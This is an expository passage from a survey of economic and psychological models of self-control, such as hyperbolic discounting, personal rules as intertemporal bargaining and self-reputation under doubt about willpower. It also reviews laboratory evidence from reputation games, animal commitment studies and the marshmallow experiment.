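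The same issue arises when impulses last for several periods. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Supplement to “Timing and Self-Control”*, assume that the planner chooses its control once, at the start of each impulse's life, and can't change it while that impulse lasts. They note that without this assumption the planner and the impulse would be playing a repeated game. The outcome they predict would still be an equilibrium, since the planner doesn't want to depart from its plan. But there could be other equilibria, in which the impulse doesn't follow the planner's suggestion because of what it expects to happen next. Fudenberg and Levine set these aside because they think of impulses as too naive to play that way.

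The break game can show how control and trust interact. In the version where the planner decides about the break only after the impulse has waited, the impulse gets 1 if it rests at once, 3 if it waits and the break comes, and 0 if it waits in vain. If it believes the break will come with probability *p*, its expected payoff from waiting is 3*p*. Suppose the planner can also control the impulse directly, but loses γ for each unit by which the impulse's expected payoff from waiting falls short of its payoff from resting at once. When *p* is below one third, the planner loses γ(1 − 3*p*) by making the impulse wait, and this loss shrinks as the impulse's trust in the break grows. When *p* is at least one third, the planner needs no direct control.

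Control can also make trust harder to sustain. A planner that the impulses don't trust can force them to wait and then work through the break, for a payoff of 3 − γ. If γ is below 1, this is more than the 2 it would get by keeping its promises, so it has no use for a reputation. If γ is between 1 and 2, the planner would do better to be trusted, but losing that trust hurts it less because it can fall back on control. If a single skipped break ends trust for good, the planner keeps its promises only when δ is at least 1/γ. At γ = 1.25, δ must be at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 without direct control. A person with strong willpower might therefore be less reliable about keeping promises to herself, because she can get her work done without them.

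Control can also help a planner that has no record. In this version of the game, distrust could last forever because an impulse that rests at once never finds out whether the break would have come. A planner with direct control can make the first few impulses wait and then give each of them the break. If the impulses initially assign a probability of 0.01 to the planner being the kind that always gives the break, it needs to do this at most four times before they wait voluntarily. At δ = 0.99 and γ = 1.5, this is worth at least 1.94 to the planner, compared with 1.5 if it kept forcing distrustful impulses to wait and skipped every break. It works only if the impulses don't take control as a sign that the planner is unreliable. For example, someone might lock her phone in a drawer for the first week of a new schedule, take every break she promised herself, and then find that she can leave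 the drawer unlocked.

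## Can a series of momentary selves restrain itself without a planner?

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, explains how self-control is possible without a planner. He treats a person as a succession of momentary selves, each of which chooses whatever looks best at the time. No self outlasts the others or has authority over them. He argues that they can still keep a resolution, because each has some interest in what the later ones do.

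### How value falls with delay

Ainslie argues that people and other animals don't discount at a constant rate, as Strotz's consistent person does, but hyperbolically. A reward that would be worth *V* immediately is worth

$$\frac{V}{1+kD}$$

after a delay of *D*, where *k* measures impatience. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out. With *k* = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 1 at a delay of 10 and still 0.27 at a delay of 40. A constant discount factor that gave the same value at a delay of 10 would leave only 0.001 at a delay of 40.

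Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's preferences. Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* describes a demonstration that Ainslie uses with audiences. When he asks them to choose between an imaginary cheque for 100 dollars now and one for 200 dollars that they can't cash for three years, more than half usually prefer the 100. When he adds six years to both dates, almost everyone prefers the 200. By the formula, anyone with a *k* above one third per year would switch this way.

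Most economists use a simpler version, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson adapted in the 1990s from a 1968 model of how generations provide for each other. A self that receives $u_t$ after *t* periods values the whole stream at

$$u_0+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t}u_t ,$$

where β is less than 1. The extra factor β applies equally to everything that isn't immediate. The person therefore ranks two future rewards consistently until one of them is available now.

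Neither formula requires a separate impulse. Ainslie doubts that temptation usually comes from an aroused appetite, since people also put off dull chores, and a failure to save for retirement can last far longer than any arousal. The parts of a person also don't have fixed roles. A person's wish for revenge may conflict with her long-term relationships, but to satisfy it she also has to resist the urge to strike too soon.

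Without a planner, it is less obvious which of her preferences should count as rational. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, consider two standards: that her preferences stay consistent over time, or that she gets what she would have chosen furthest in advance.

### Six now or ten later

Suppose the person at the desk has no planner. Whenever she gets tired, her current self can take a distracted rest at once, worth 6, or finish the page and take a proper rest one period later, worth 10. Each self halves all later payoffs (β = ½) and, for simplicity, doesn't discount them further (δ = 1). The proper rest is then worth 5 to the current self, so it takes the distracted rest if it considers this choice alone. To the self one period earlier, the distracted rest was worth 3 and the proper rest 5, so each self would like the next one to wait.

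Now suppose she will face the same choice again next period. The present self's total payoff depends on both choices:

| | Next self waits | Next self takes the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Present self waits** | 10 | 8 |
| **Present self takes the 6** | 11 | 9 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the next self does, the present self gets 1 more by taking the 6 than by waiting. But if the present self expects the next self to make the same choice it does, waiting yields 10 and taking the 6 yields 9, so it waits.

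A wholly myopic self gets 6 by taking the distracted rest and nothing by waiting, no matter how many later choices would match its own. The impulses in the break game were wholly myopic, so they could not restrain themselves for the sake of later rounds. Momentary selves can restrain themselves this way only if they are short-lived but not myopic, like the brothers in Strotz's example.

They don't need to care much about the future if enough choices are linked. A self that expects *n* later choices to match its own gets 6 + 6β*n* by taking and 10β(*n* + 1) by waiting. Waiting is at least as good when

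$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{6}{10+4n},$$

which is 0.6 for a single choice, about 0.43 with one later choice and 0.12 with ten.

The link between the present choice and later ones can also be weak. Waiting lowers the present self's payoff by 1, and each later self that waits instead of taking raises it by 2. With ten later choices, waiting now only has to make each later self 5 percentage points more likely to wait for the expected gain to offset the loss.

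Linking choices doesn't help everyone who would take the 6 in a single choice. In the table below, all three people value a reward of 10 next period at 5. Each cell gives the total from always taking the 6, then the total from always waiting.

| Linked choices | Constant discounting (δ = ½) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = ½, δ = 1) | Hyperbolic (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 |
| 2 | 9, 7.5 | 9, 10 | 9, 8.3 |
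| 4 | 11.3, 9.4 | 15, 20 | 12.5, 12.8 |
| 10 | 12, 10 | 33, 50 | 17.6, 20.2 |

With constant discounting, adding pairs raises both totals in the same proportion, so the person always takes the 6. The hyperbolic discounter starts to wait when four choices are linked.

Ainslie thinks the quasi-hyperbolic model makes this too easy by assuming a δ close to 1. In his view, people are born with steep discount curves and only later learn to value the future as a careful investor does, so a theory of self-control should explain that patience rather than assume it. He compares a hyperbolic curve with an exponential one, which has a constant discount factor. Both value a reward of 10 at 1 when it is ten time units away. Ten units before the first of ten such rewards, spaced ten units apart, the series is worth 3.08 on the hyperbolic curve and 1.11 on the exponential one. Adding more rewards hardly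 raises the exponential value.

This is a reasonable objection to the model as an account of where patience comes from, but an adult who already has a high δ may still benefit from linking her choices. With δ = 0.95 and an endless series of matching choices, a quasi-hyperbolic self waits if β is at least about 0.08.

### Every choice as a test case

The present self would do best by taking the 6 while all later selves wait, which is worth 11 in the first table. Scott-Kakures gives the example of the writer John Cheever, whose journals describe waking disgust in the small hours at his drinking and a whiskey bottle every noon. At noon, he most wants to drink now and abstain from then on. A theory of personal rules has to explain what stops him from making an exception "just this once" every day.

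Ainslie's explanation is that a person uses her present choice to predict her later ones, because how she behaves today is some of the best evidence she has of what she will do tomorrow. If she gives in, she becomes less confident that she will hold out in future, and then has less reason to hold out at all. Ainslie describes this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which nobody retaliates. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink won't be punished by a later self, but she may stop believing that she will stay sober, and that belief was her reason for refusing the next drink.

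Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment by John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing a cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke after today, one cigarette now seems harmless. These cases correspond to the two columns of the prisoner's dilemma, where taking the 6 is better whichever way the next choice is fixed. Refusing makes sense only if it could affect what she does later.

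A rule of this kind depends on which choices she regards as similar. She might decide that drinking on New Year's Eve doesn't predict whether she'll drink during the rest of the year, but then she could decide the same about her birthday, or Saturdays. The line between some drinking and none is easier to defend than one between moderate and excessive drinking. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters lost weight long term. He attributes the difference partly to the fact that dieters can't give up food altogether. The comparison fits his theory but is weak evidence for it, because eating differs from smoking in many other ways.

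If someone keeps breaking a rule in the same circumstances, she may stop applying it there so that she can go on trusting it elsewhere. She might conclude, for example, that she has to smoke after meals. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie suggests that people may experience their rules as beliefs rather than resolutions.

Ainslie's account implies that a rule the person fully trusts should be easy to keep. Some Orthodox Jews who smoke on weekdays but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining takes little effort. Ainslie uses this as evidence against models in which how hard self-control is depends on how much pleasure a person gives up. However, abstaining on the Sabbath may also be easier because nobody around them is smoking.

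### What a lapse reveals

Bénabou and Tirole build on Ainslie's work but find him "elusive" on why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely. In their model, a person doesn't know how strong her will is. She finds out when she faces a craving, but afterwards can't recall exactly how it felt. She may still remember what she did, and if she gave in, she takes that as evidence that her will is weak.

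The model covers two days. Each morning she decides whether to try to restrain herself, and if she tries, she faces a craving in the afternoon. The following payoffs are an example that meets Bénabou and Tirole's conditions:

- If she doesn't try, she gets 6 immediately.
- If she tries and gives in, she gets 7 later.
- If she holds out, she gets 13 later, but the craving costs her 3.

Temptation distorts both decisions. In the morning, the immediate 6 counts as much as 8 later. In the afternoon, the craving counts as 4 if her will is strong (β = 0.75) and about 6.7 if it is weak (β = 0.45). Holding out brings 6 more than giving in. If she gives no thought to the next day, she therefore holds out if her will is strong and gives in if it is weak.

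That is what happens on the second day, which is the last. If ρ is the probability she gives to having a strong will, she tries on the second morning only when

$$10\rho+7(1-\rho)\ge 8 ,$$

that is, when ρ is at least one third. But on the first day she wants her second-day self to try whether she is strong or weak, since even a failed attempt is worth 7 rather than 6. Her confidence is therefore worth protecting.

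Suppose she starts with a confidence of 0.4 and discovers on the first afternoon that her will is weak. If she gives in and remembers it, she won't try tomorrow and will lose 1. She would remember a lapse with probability 0.8, so her expected loss from giving in is 0.8. Her net loss today from holding out is only about 0.7, so she holds out. She behaves exactly as a strong-willed person would, just as an ordinary chain store fights to be taken for a tough one.

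If her initial confidence is 0.2, she can't do this every time. A success that strong and weak people achieve equally often would teach her nothing, and 0.2 isn't enough to make her try the next day. In equilibrium, a weak-willed person holds out three times in eight. Allowing for forgotten lapses, she has an even chance of reaching the second day with no lapse to remember, while a strong-willed person always does. If she remembers none, her confidence rises to

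$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.5}=\frac13 ,$$

which is just enough to make her willing to try again.

Outside control would prevent this gain. If strict parents had made her behave well on the first day, she would have learned nothing about her will from succeeding. Her confidence would still be 0.2, and once she was free to choose, she wouldn't try.

Poor memory also weakens the rule. With these numbers, a weak-willed person always gives in if she is less than two-thirds likely to remember a lapse. A diary could help, even if she doesn't want to record her lapses. Bénabou and Tirole show that she can record only her successes, because she will later count a blank page against herself. This works as long as inventing a convincing success takes enough effort.

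### How a rule becomes compulsive

Sometimes giving in is the right choice. Suppose that on one day in five she is ill and the craving lowers her payoff by 6.5 instead of 3. Holding out is then worth 6.5 in all, less than the 7 she gets by giving in, so a sensible rule would allow an exception.

Suppose also that a weak-willed person now has a β of 0.4, low enough that she gives in even on ordinary days. A strong-willed person can expect an average of 9.4 tomorrow if she tries and 6 if she doesn't. If a lapse today would convince her that she is weak, holding out protects that gain of 3.4. When she is ill, the craving counts as about 8.7, but holding out brings 6 now and protects 3.4 tomorrow, so she holds out. She would be better off if she could give in without losing confidence.

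Whether she can depends partly on her initial confidence. She now needs a confidence of about 0.42 to try on the second day. If she starts at 0.6 and will remember that she was ill, there are two possible interpretations of a lapse, and each leads to behaviour that makes it correct. If strong and weak people both give in when ill, she learns nothing from a lapse on such a day, so her confidence stays at 0.6 and she tries again the next day. But if strong people hold out even when ill, a lapse proves that she is weak.

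If her self-confidence starts at 0.3, the lenient interpretation doesn't help her, because 0.3 is too low to make her try again, so she has to prove that she is strong. Low self-confidence therefore makes compulsive rules more likely in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Not remembering past excuses reliably has a similar effect on a strong-willed person. She judges a lapse more harshly because she can't be sure later that she was really ill. A weak-willed person tends to exploit the same uncertainty and give in more often.

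Bénabou and Tirole apply this to miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. To an observer, such a person seems to care too much about the future, but in the model she acts out of fear that she cares too little. The model shows that doubt about one's own will could produce a rule this harsh, but not that real compulsions start this way.

### Having enough to lose

In *Poverty and Self-Control*, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015) study personal rules that don't depend on doubt about one's willpower. Each self knows its own preferences, which are quasi-hyperbolic, and decides how much to spend and save. A personal rule is any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between these selves. A self keeps to a saving plan because overspending now would lead a later self to overspend too.

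Their working paper of the same title (2013) shows that the most severe credible punishment for a lapse is one spending binge by the next self, followed by a return to the best available saving plan or something close to it.

The same pattern works in the choice between 6 now and 10 later. Suppose every self waits unless the one before it broke the rule. After a breach, the next self takes the 6, which doesn't count as another breach, and the one after it waits again. A self that breaks the rule gets 6 now plus half of the next self's 6, or 9 in total. It would get 10 by keeping the rule, so it waits.

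When wealth is low and a person can't borrow much, the next self has little to spend on a binge, so the threat of one does little to restrain the current self. In one simulation, Bernheim and colleagues set β at 0.4, δ at 0.8 and the return on savings at 30 per cent. Below a certain level of wealth, no rule stops the person from running down her assets until she reaches her borrowing limit. Above it, some rules let her wealth grow. Bernheim and colleagues also prove that whenever saving is possible at some levels of wealth but not at others, there is a poverty trap at the lowest levels and a higher level from which wealth can grow without limit.

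The poor and the rich have the same preferences in this model. Without the borrowing limit, wealth would not affect self-control, because any rule that worked for a rich person would work for a poor one on a smaller scale. Having something to lose isn't an exact explanation, however, because the worst credible punishment in the simulation sometimes becomes milder as wealth rises. This makes the theorem harder to prove than one would expect from this intuition.

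The results imply that an account that locks money away helps someone who is too poor to keep a saving rule unaided, but can make self-control harder for a richer person. The threat of a later binge was what kept her saving, and locking the money away weakens that threat. Bernheim and colleagues therefore favour accounts that lock savings until the saver reaches a target and then release all of them. Easier credit makes a possible binge larger, which helps more people to start saving, but those who still can't save fall further into debt.

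All this assumes that the game has no known last period, because otherwise the rule would unravel as the chain store's threats did. Bénabou and Tirole's mechanism, however, works over just two days because it depends on doubt about the person's type.

### Why should one choice be a precedent?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected to Ainslie's account in 1999. As Scott-Kakures restates the objection, a person who abstained yesterday may have grounds to predict that she will abstain today, but that prediction doesn't seem to give her a reason to abstain. She would be treating her own behaviour as evidence when she should be deciding what to do.

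Much depends on whether later selves respond to the present choice. Suppose they don't, and her choices match only because they all reflect the same fixed character. Waiting today would then be good news about tomorrow's choice, but that choice would already be settled, as in the angel's two predictions, and she would get 1 more by taking the 6. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory that Ainslie also discusses, raises the question of whether it can be rational to wait for the sake of the good news.

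Ainslie himself answers that the present choice does affect later ones. Later selves remember it and change what they expect of the selves that follow, and those expectations are part of their reason to wait. This answers the objection if she already treats lapses as precedents. If she believed her present choice made no difference to later ones, she would take the 6 every time, and her behaviour would confirm that belief too. Self-prediction can keep a rule going, but it doesn't explain why she follows that rule rather than another, or none. Ainslie accepts this. He thinks people's choices are unpredictable in this way, and that economists have neglected self-prediction because they want a single forecast from a given set of motives.

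Bénabou and Tirole can explain why a lapse matters. It is evidence of the strength of a person's will, a lasting trait that tomorrow's self needs to know about before deciding whether to try. The explanation requires her to forget how strong her cravings felt, since otherwise she would learn nothing from her actions. Ainslie calls this a "roundabout route" to a result that hyperbolic discounting already provides, but hyperbolic discounting only explains why a self would wait if its choice set a precedent, not why the choice sets one.

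According to Ainslie, Bratman proposes instead that willpower consists in not reconsidering a plan once it is made. This probably describes many resolutions that people keep without much thought. Ainslie replies that people also reconsider their plans during a temptation, fully aware of both options, and still resist.

### Would a later self carry out the threat?

Kocherlakota (1996) raised another problem for rules that depend on punishment in *Reconsideration-Proofness*. Suppose the rule is that after a single lapse, every later self takes the 6. Once the lapse has happened, this punishment hurts all of them. Over any two choices, the current self would get 9 by carrying out the punishment and 10 if everyone went back to waiting. Separate players might find it hard to agree to start over, but a person only has to reconsider. If she expects to forgive herself, the threat won't stop her from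 lapsing.

Kocherlakota proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium that would survive such second thoughts. *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) gives a method for finding these equilibria that covers four of Kocherlakota's five examples. But they don't always exist when something such as wealth carries over from one period to the next.

Bernheim and colleagues point out that their punishment doesn't hurt the self that carries it out. In the example, the self after a lapse takes the 6 and expects the next self to wait, for a total of 11. If it forgave the lapse and waited, it would get at most 10. The punishment hurts only the self that broke the rule, which would have preferred the next self to wait.

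But this arrangement gives every other self a reason to envy the one that punishes. A self that is supposed to wait gets 10, while one that comes after a lapse gets 11, although both face exactly the same choice. Only the history differs, so the self that is supposed to wait could decide to treat today as the day after a lapse, which is another form of the excuse "just this once". Prescott and Ríos-Rull made a similar argument about overlapping generations.

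In the learning model, a person can't escape the effects of a lapse by deciding to start again, because the lapse has changed what she knows. If she remembers giving in on the first day, she concludes that her will is weak. On the second day she then expects a payoff of only 7 from trying, while the immediate payoff of 6 counts as 8. She therefore prefers to give up, and thinking it over would not change her mind.

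## What do experiments show?

Economists have tested reputation theory by paying people to play the games, and psychologists have tested ideas about self-control by watching how people and animals choose between rewards. The theory is most likely to hold in the economists' games, because every player is a whole person who has motives, remembers earlier rounds and can guess what others will do. Failure there would count against any application to cravings, but success would not show whether cravings behave like players at all, nor would it be evidence for direct control or for bargaining among selves.

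### A borrower and eight lenders

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, set up a lending game that closely resembles the break game with a known end. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets a loan then repays or defaults. Later lenders see what happened. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version, in a laboratory currency:

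| | Lender | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| **No loan** | 10 | 10 |
| **Loan, then repayment** | 40 | 60 |
| **Loan, then default** | −100 | 150 |

In this version, one borrower in three had payoffs that made repaying the best choice even in a single round. Lenders knew the proportion but not which kind of borrower they faced.

A lender gains by lending only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79 per cent. The equilibrium follows Kreps and Wilson's pattern for the chain store, with early repayments in place of early fights. With these payoffs, the predicted chance that an ordinary borrower defaults on a loan is as follows (the last column is explained below):

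| Round | One in three honest | With a further "homemade" doubt of 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 19% | 0% |
| 5 | 35% | 14% |
| 6 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Camerer and Weigelt ran six sessions, three in which a third of borrowers were honest and three in which a tenth were. Participants played the eight-round game many times, and the researchers concentrated on the last two thirds of each session, when participants had some experience. Defaults became more common towards the end of the game, as predicted, but borrowers repaid later into the game and more often than predicted. Lending was often close to the prediction, but some lenders lent to borrowers who had already defaulted. The theory rules this out because only an ordinary borrower would ever default.

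Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment by supposing that lenders expected some ordinary borrowers to behave like honest ones. If lenders put that share at 17 per cent, a borrower starts with a better reputation and can wait longer before defaulting. In the version above, the lenders' initial belief rises from 33 to about 45 per cent, and the first defaults move from round four to round five. Camerer and Weigelt estimated nearly the same share from both sets of sessions, and again got about 17 per cent in further sessions without any honest borrowers.

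That agreement is striking, but it depends only on the first round in which borrowers default in significant numbers, which is a small part of the data. Schmidt instead fitted the models to every decision, allowing for mistakes by assuming that a coin toss replaces some proportion of the players' intended actions. In the sessions with no honest borrowers, the standard theory predicts no loans, and it fitted so badly that the best estimate of this proportion was 100 per cent. Adding a homemade doubt reduced it to 48 per cent in the first third of play and 19 per cent in the last third. Some such doubt therefore seems necessary, but its estimated size varied between experimental designs, so the 17 per cent figure probably does not hold in general.

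Schmidt also considered whether lenders expect borrowers to slip occasionally. Suppose a borrower's reputation is 0.9, ordinary borrowers intend to repay 80 per cent of the time, and lenders think one action in ten is random. A default then lowers the reputation to about 0.66, whereas it would fall to zero if lenders expected no slips. This would explain why some lenders forgave a default. In the sessions with few or no honest borrowers, however, allowing for slips improved the model only in the last third of play.

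Neral and Ochs published a harder test in 1992. They reduced what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting and left the lenders' payoffs alone. In the equilibrium, each side's odds keep the other side indifferent, so the borrower's default rate depends only on the lenders' payoffs. It should therefore stay the same, while lenders should lend less. Common sense suggests instead that a weaker temptation should mean fewer defaults and more loans. For example, if the payoff from defaulting fell from 150 to 100, the equilibrium chance of a loan in the later rounds, after a repayment, should fall from 64 to 44 per cent. Schmidt reports that the data contradicted both equilibrium predictions, and that adding a homemade doubt to the model could not make them fit.

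People in these experiments clearly understood that a good record is valuable until the game nears its end, but they did not randomise with the exact probabilities the theory requires. The first finding matters more for the analogy with a mind, because few people would expect tiredness to respond to a planner with an exact probability such as nine in fourteen.

### Fighting when nobody is tough

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran the chain-store game in the laboratory, with one monopolist facing eight entrants. Weak monopolists, who lost money by fighting, fought early entrants at high rates. They did so even in sessions where the experimenters had included no strong monopolists, and where Selten's argument implies that nobody should ever fight. The results also contradicted several specific predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and departed from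 more general versions of it.

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs but varied the number of entrants each defender met, with eight in some sessions at Princeton and four in others. A weak defender got 160 by giving way to a challenge and 70 by fighting it. Entrants knew that one defender in three was committed to fighting. A fight can deter fewer later entrants in the short game, so weak defenders should give way much sooner there.

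At least in the early rounds, defenders facing four entrants fought as often as those facing eight. Compared with the equilibrium, defenders fought too rarely against the first entrants and too often against the last ones. They fought more as they gained experience, but some participants still played badly, and others seemed not to care much about maximising their earnings.

The entrants' behaviour is more useful here because they are the short-lived players. Entrants who had seen a defender give way were significantly more likely to challenge than those who had not. So reputation influenced people who had only their own round to think about. But impulses may lack both kinds of information that the entrants had. The entrants could read an accurate record of past fights on a screen, and the experimenters had told them how common committed defenders were.

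### Does it matter whether the opponent comes back?

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the equilibrium is the same whether a chain with a reputation to protect meets twenty rivals once each or one rival twenty times. Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling compared the two cases in *Information value and externalities in reputation building* (2011), using a chain-store game and a game between buyers and sellers. In both games, a single long-run opponent tested the reputation builder significantly more often than a series of strangers did.

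Their explanation is that reputation builders behave more predictably than the equilibrium requires, so finding out how one of them responds is worth more than it should be. A long-run opponent who runs the test can use the answer in later rounds. A stranger bears the cost of the test and leaves the answer to whoever comes next. (Neral and Ochs had departed from Camerer and Weigelt's design in just this respect, by having the same lender return for all six rounds, which complicates any comparison of the two experiments.)

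This is the most direct evidence from games between people that an opponent's lifespan affects how it plays, beyond what the standard theory allows for. If impulses resembled those strangers, each would have too little reason to wait and see whether the break comes, even though later impulses would learn from it. The problem would be worse in the purchase version of the break game, where distrust produces no evidence.

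Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, studied the same problem in an artificial online market. A buyer and a seller each keep 35 if there is no trade. If the buyer pays and the seller ships the goods, each ends up with 50. A seller who keeps the money and ships nothing ends up with 70 and leaves the buyer with 0. In one market, participants met a stranger in every round and knew nothing about that person's past. A second added feedback on sellers' past actions, and a third paired the same two people throughout.

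Without feedback, a seller had nothing to gain by shipping, yet sellers shipped about 39 per cent of the time. Buyers needed a 70 per cent chance of delivery to break even, so the more than a third who bought lost money on average. Feedback raised the shipping rate to about 73 per cent, which made buying just worthwhile, and the share of possible trades that were completed rose from about one in seven to two in five. Lasting partners completed about three in four. Strangers may have traded less than partners even with feedback because a buyer who tries out an unknown seller mostly benefits other buyers.

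The sellers who shipped to strangers with no record at stake don't fit neatly into the strict definition of a short-lived player. They cared only about the current round in the sense that nothing they did could affect their later earnings, but many evidently also cared about fairness or disliked cheating. An impulse has no obvious equivalent of these motives, so the fact that people sometimes cooperate in a single round isn't a reason to expect cooperation from cravings. Altruism may also account for some of what looks like reputation building. Tingley and Walter mention an experiment by Cooper and colleagues on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a reputation for tit-for-tat explained relatively few of the players' choices.

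Grosskopf and Sarin tested in 2010 whether reputation could also do harm, as it does to the mechanic who avoids needed engine repairs. They varied whether short-run players could see a long-run player's past choices, both in games where this should help the long-run player in theory and in games where it should hurt. Reputation rarely did harm, and its benefits were smaller than predicted. When protecting a reputation meant treating the other player badly, concern for that player usually outweighed concern for reputation. The bad-reputation result therefore looks fragile among people. It might be less fragile between a planner and its impulses, but only if the planner cares less about the impulses than these participants did about strangers.

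### Animals that tie their own hands

Experiments provide good evidence that self-control involves a conflict within one individual. Ainslie reviews studies in which pigeons and people prefer the larger of two rewards while both are distant, then switch to the smaller one as it gets close. Pigeons will also peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a little food immediately and more food after a delay. In another experiment, animals pressed a lever to commit themselves in advance to a small shock, rather than face a later choice between that shock immediately and a larger one after a delay.

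The animal experiments rule out two explanations that might account for the same behaviour in people, that participants are guessing what the experimenter wants or that they are following a cultural rule about prudence. The experiments do little to distinguish between the theories. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, commitment is easy while the temptation is still distant. In Ainslie's, an earlier self has different preferences from a later one and acts on them. Both can explain why a pigeon pecks the key without assuming that it has a reputation with its later selves.

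One variation is harder to explain with a very short-lived impulse. Some people prefer 50 dollars in one year to 100 dollars in three years, but don't prefer 50 dollars in four years to 100 dollars in six. Even in the first choice, the smaller sum is a year away. An impulse with a one-day horizon, like the one Fudenberg and Levine fitted to data on risk and delay, would give practically no weight to either sum, so it shouldn't affect the choice. The reversal supports Ainslie's assumption that the discount rate keeps falling over years, although it doesn't show any bargaining.

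### Cake or fruit salad

In 1999 Shiv and Fedorikhin gave students a two-digit or seven-digit number to memorise and sent them to another room to report it. On the way, the students chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Among those with two digits to remember, 41 per cent took the cake, compared with 63 per cent of those with seven. When a photograph replaced the real food, the longer number made no reliable difference.

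This is the best-known evidence for direct control, and it fits the version with rising costs. In the earlier choice between 10 units now and 15 later, resisting gains 4.25, and forgoing *x* units costs 0.03*x*². If holding seven digits in mind uses as much control as forgoing 5 units, the digits alone cost 0.75, and the digits plus the refusal cost 6.75. Refusing now costs 6 instead of 3, which is more than the 4.25 it gains, so the person takes the smaller reward. If each unit always cost the same, the digits would make no difference. The result with photographs fits too, since a picture of a cake is less tempting than a real one.

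A bargaining theorist could reply that keeping a personal rule also takes attention. Someone rehearsing seven digits may not think about how eating cake today sets a precedent for tomorrow. The experiment didn't measure how the students expected to behave later, so it can't exclude this explanation. It also involved a single snack, and most of the students may have had no rule about cake. On balance, the experiment only moderately favours direct control.

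### Choosing five times at once

A more distinctive prediction of Ainslie's theory is that a person who chooses a whole series of rewards together should be more patient than one who chooses them one by one. Kirby and Guastello tested this in 2001. As Ainslie describes it, they first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each undergraduate strictly preferred to a larger delayed one. Some students then made five such choices separately, several days apart. Others made all five on the first day but received the rewards on the same dates as the first group. Many more of those who chose all at once took the larger, later sums. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

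Ainslie also reports an experiment that he and Monterosso ran on rats, with sugar water as the reward. When a rat was nearly indifferent between a small early drink and a larger late one, it took the larger drink more often if one choice settled the next three trials than if it chose separately for each trial. Rats are unlikely to think about their own character, so the result supports the claim that adding up delayed rewards over a series makes the larger, later option more attractive than it is in a single choice. Hyperbolic discounting implies this effect, but discounting at a constant rate doesn't.

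Both results are weaker evidence for bargaining than they first appear, because a choice that binds all the later ones leaves no later self to bargain with. Fudenberg and Levine's planner would behave the same way. At a control cost of 0.6 a unit, it gave in to a single offer of 10 now or 15 later. If one decision settles five such choices, one per period, waiting gains about 19 after discounting. Only the first 10 is available immediately, so the control cost is still 6, and the planner resists. Forced bundling therefore favours neither theory.

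Kirby and Guastello had a third condition that comes closer to a real test. The students still made each choice separately, but the experimenters suggested that their present choice was a good indication of how they would choose later. This made them more patient than students who chose one at a time without the suggestion, though less patient than those who made all five choices together. Bargaining among selves can explain the difference, since the suggestion makes the present choice a test case, whereas direct control can't, because neither the rewards nor the effort of resisting had changed. However, students may also have inferred from the suggestion what the experimenters hoped to see, and the rat experiments can't rule this out because the suggestion can't be made to rats.

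In 2002, Monterosso and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma designed to resemble one person's successive choices. Players moved in sequence, and the experimenters sometimes gave them false reports of what the other player had done. False reports of defection reduced cooperation more than false reports of cooperation increased it. This resembles the common experience that one lapse can undo a long period of restraint. The result supports Ainslie's account only by analogy, because the players were separate people who could resent being cheated, and his account depends on later selves having no wish to retaliate.

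### Waiting for someone who keeps promises

None of these experiments measured whether an urge weakens when a person has kept her promises to herself, which is what the break game would need. A 2013 experiment by Celeste Kidd and colleagues measured something similar between people. An adult promised young children better art materials, then either brought them or came back with an apology. Each child then chose whether to eat one marshmallow or wait for the adult to return with a second. Children who had received the art materials waited about twelve minutes on average, and the others about three.

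In this experiment, a record of kept promises did affect how long children resisted a temptation. A child who doubts that a second marshmallow will arrive has little reason to wait, however strong her will. But the promises came from an adult rather than the child, and the researchers timed the waiting instead of measuring the desire for the marshmallow. A child could want the marshmallow just as much whether or not the adult had kept earlier promises, and wait longer for the reliable adult only because the second marshmallow seemed more likely to arrive. The child, as the long-lived player, would then be responding to the adult's record, and the craving would play no part in that response. The result therefore favours neither direct control nor bargaining.

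To test the break game itself, researchers would have to vary how reliably a person's own planned breaks happened, then measure how strong her urge to rest was the next time she got tired. They would also need to keep recent rest equal, because a person who has had all her breaks may feel less tired simply because she has rested more.

### Two systems in the brain, or one?

If a planner and an impulse were separate parts of the brain, direct control would have a physical basis. In 2004, McClure and colleagues looked for such parts by scanning people who chose between gift certificates for earlier and later dates. According to Ainslie's summary of this study and a 2007 follow-up, brain areas that people share with other animals responded only to imminent rewards, while areas of the prefrontal cortex that are especially developed in humans responded to rewards at every delay. The researchers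 interpreted this as an impatient system competing with a patient one.

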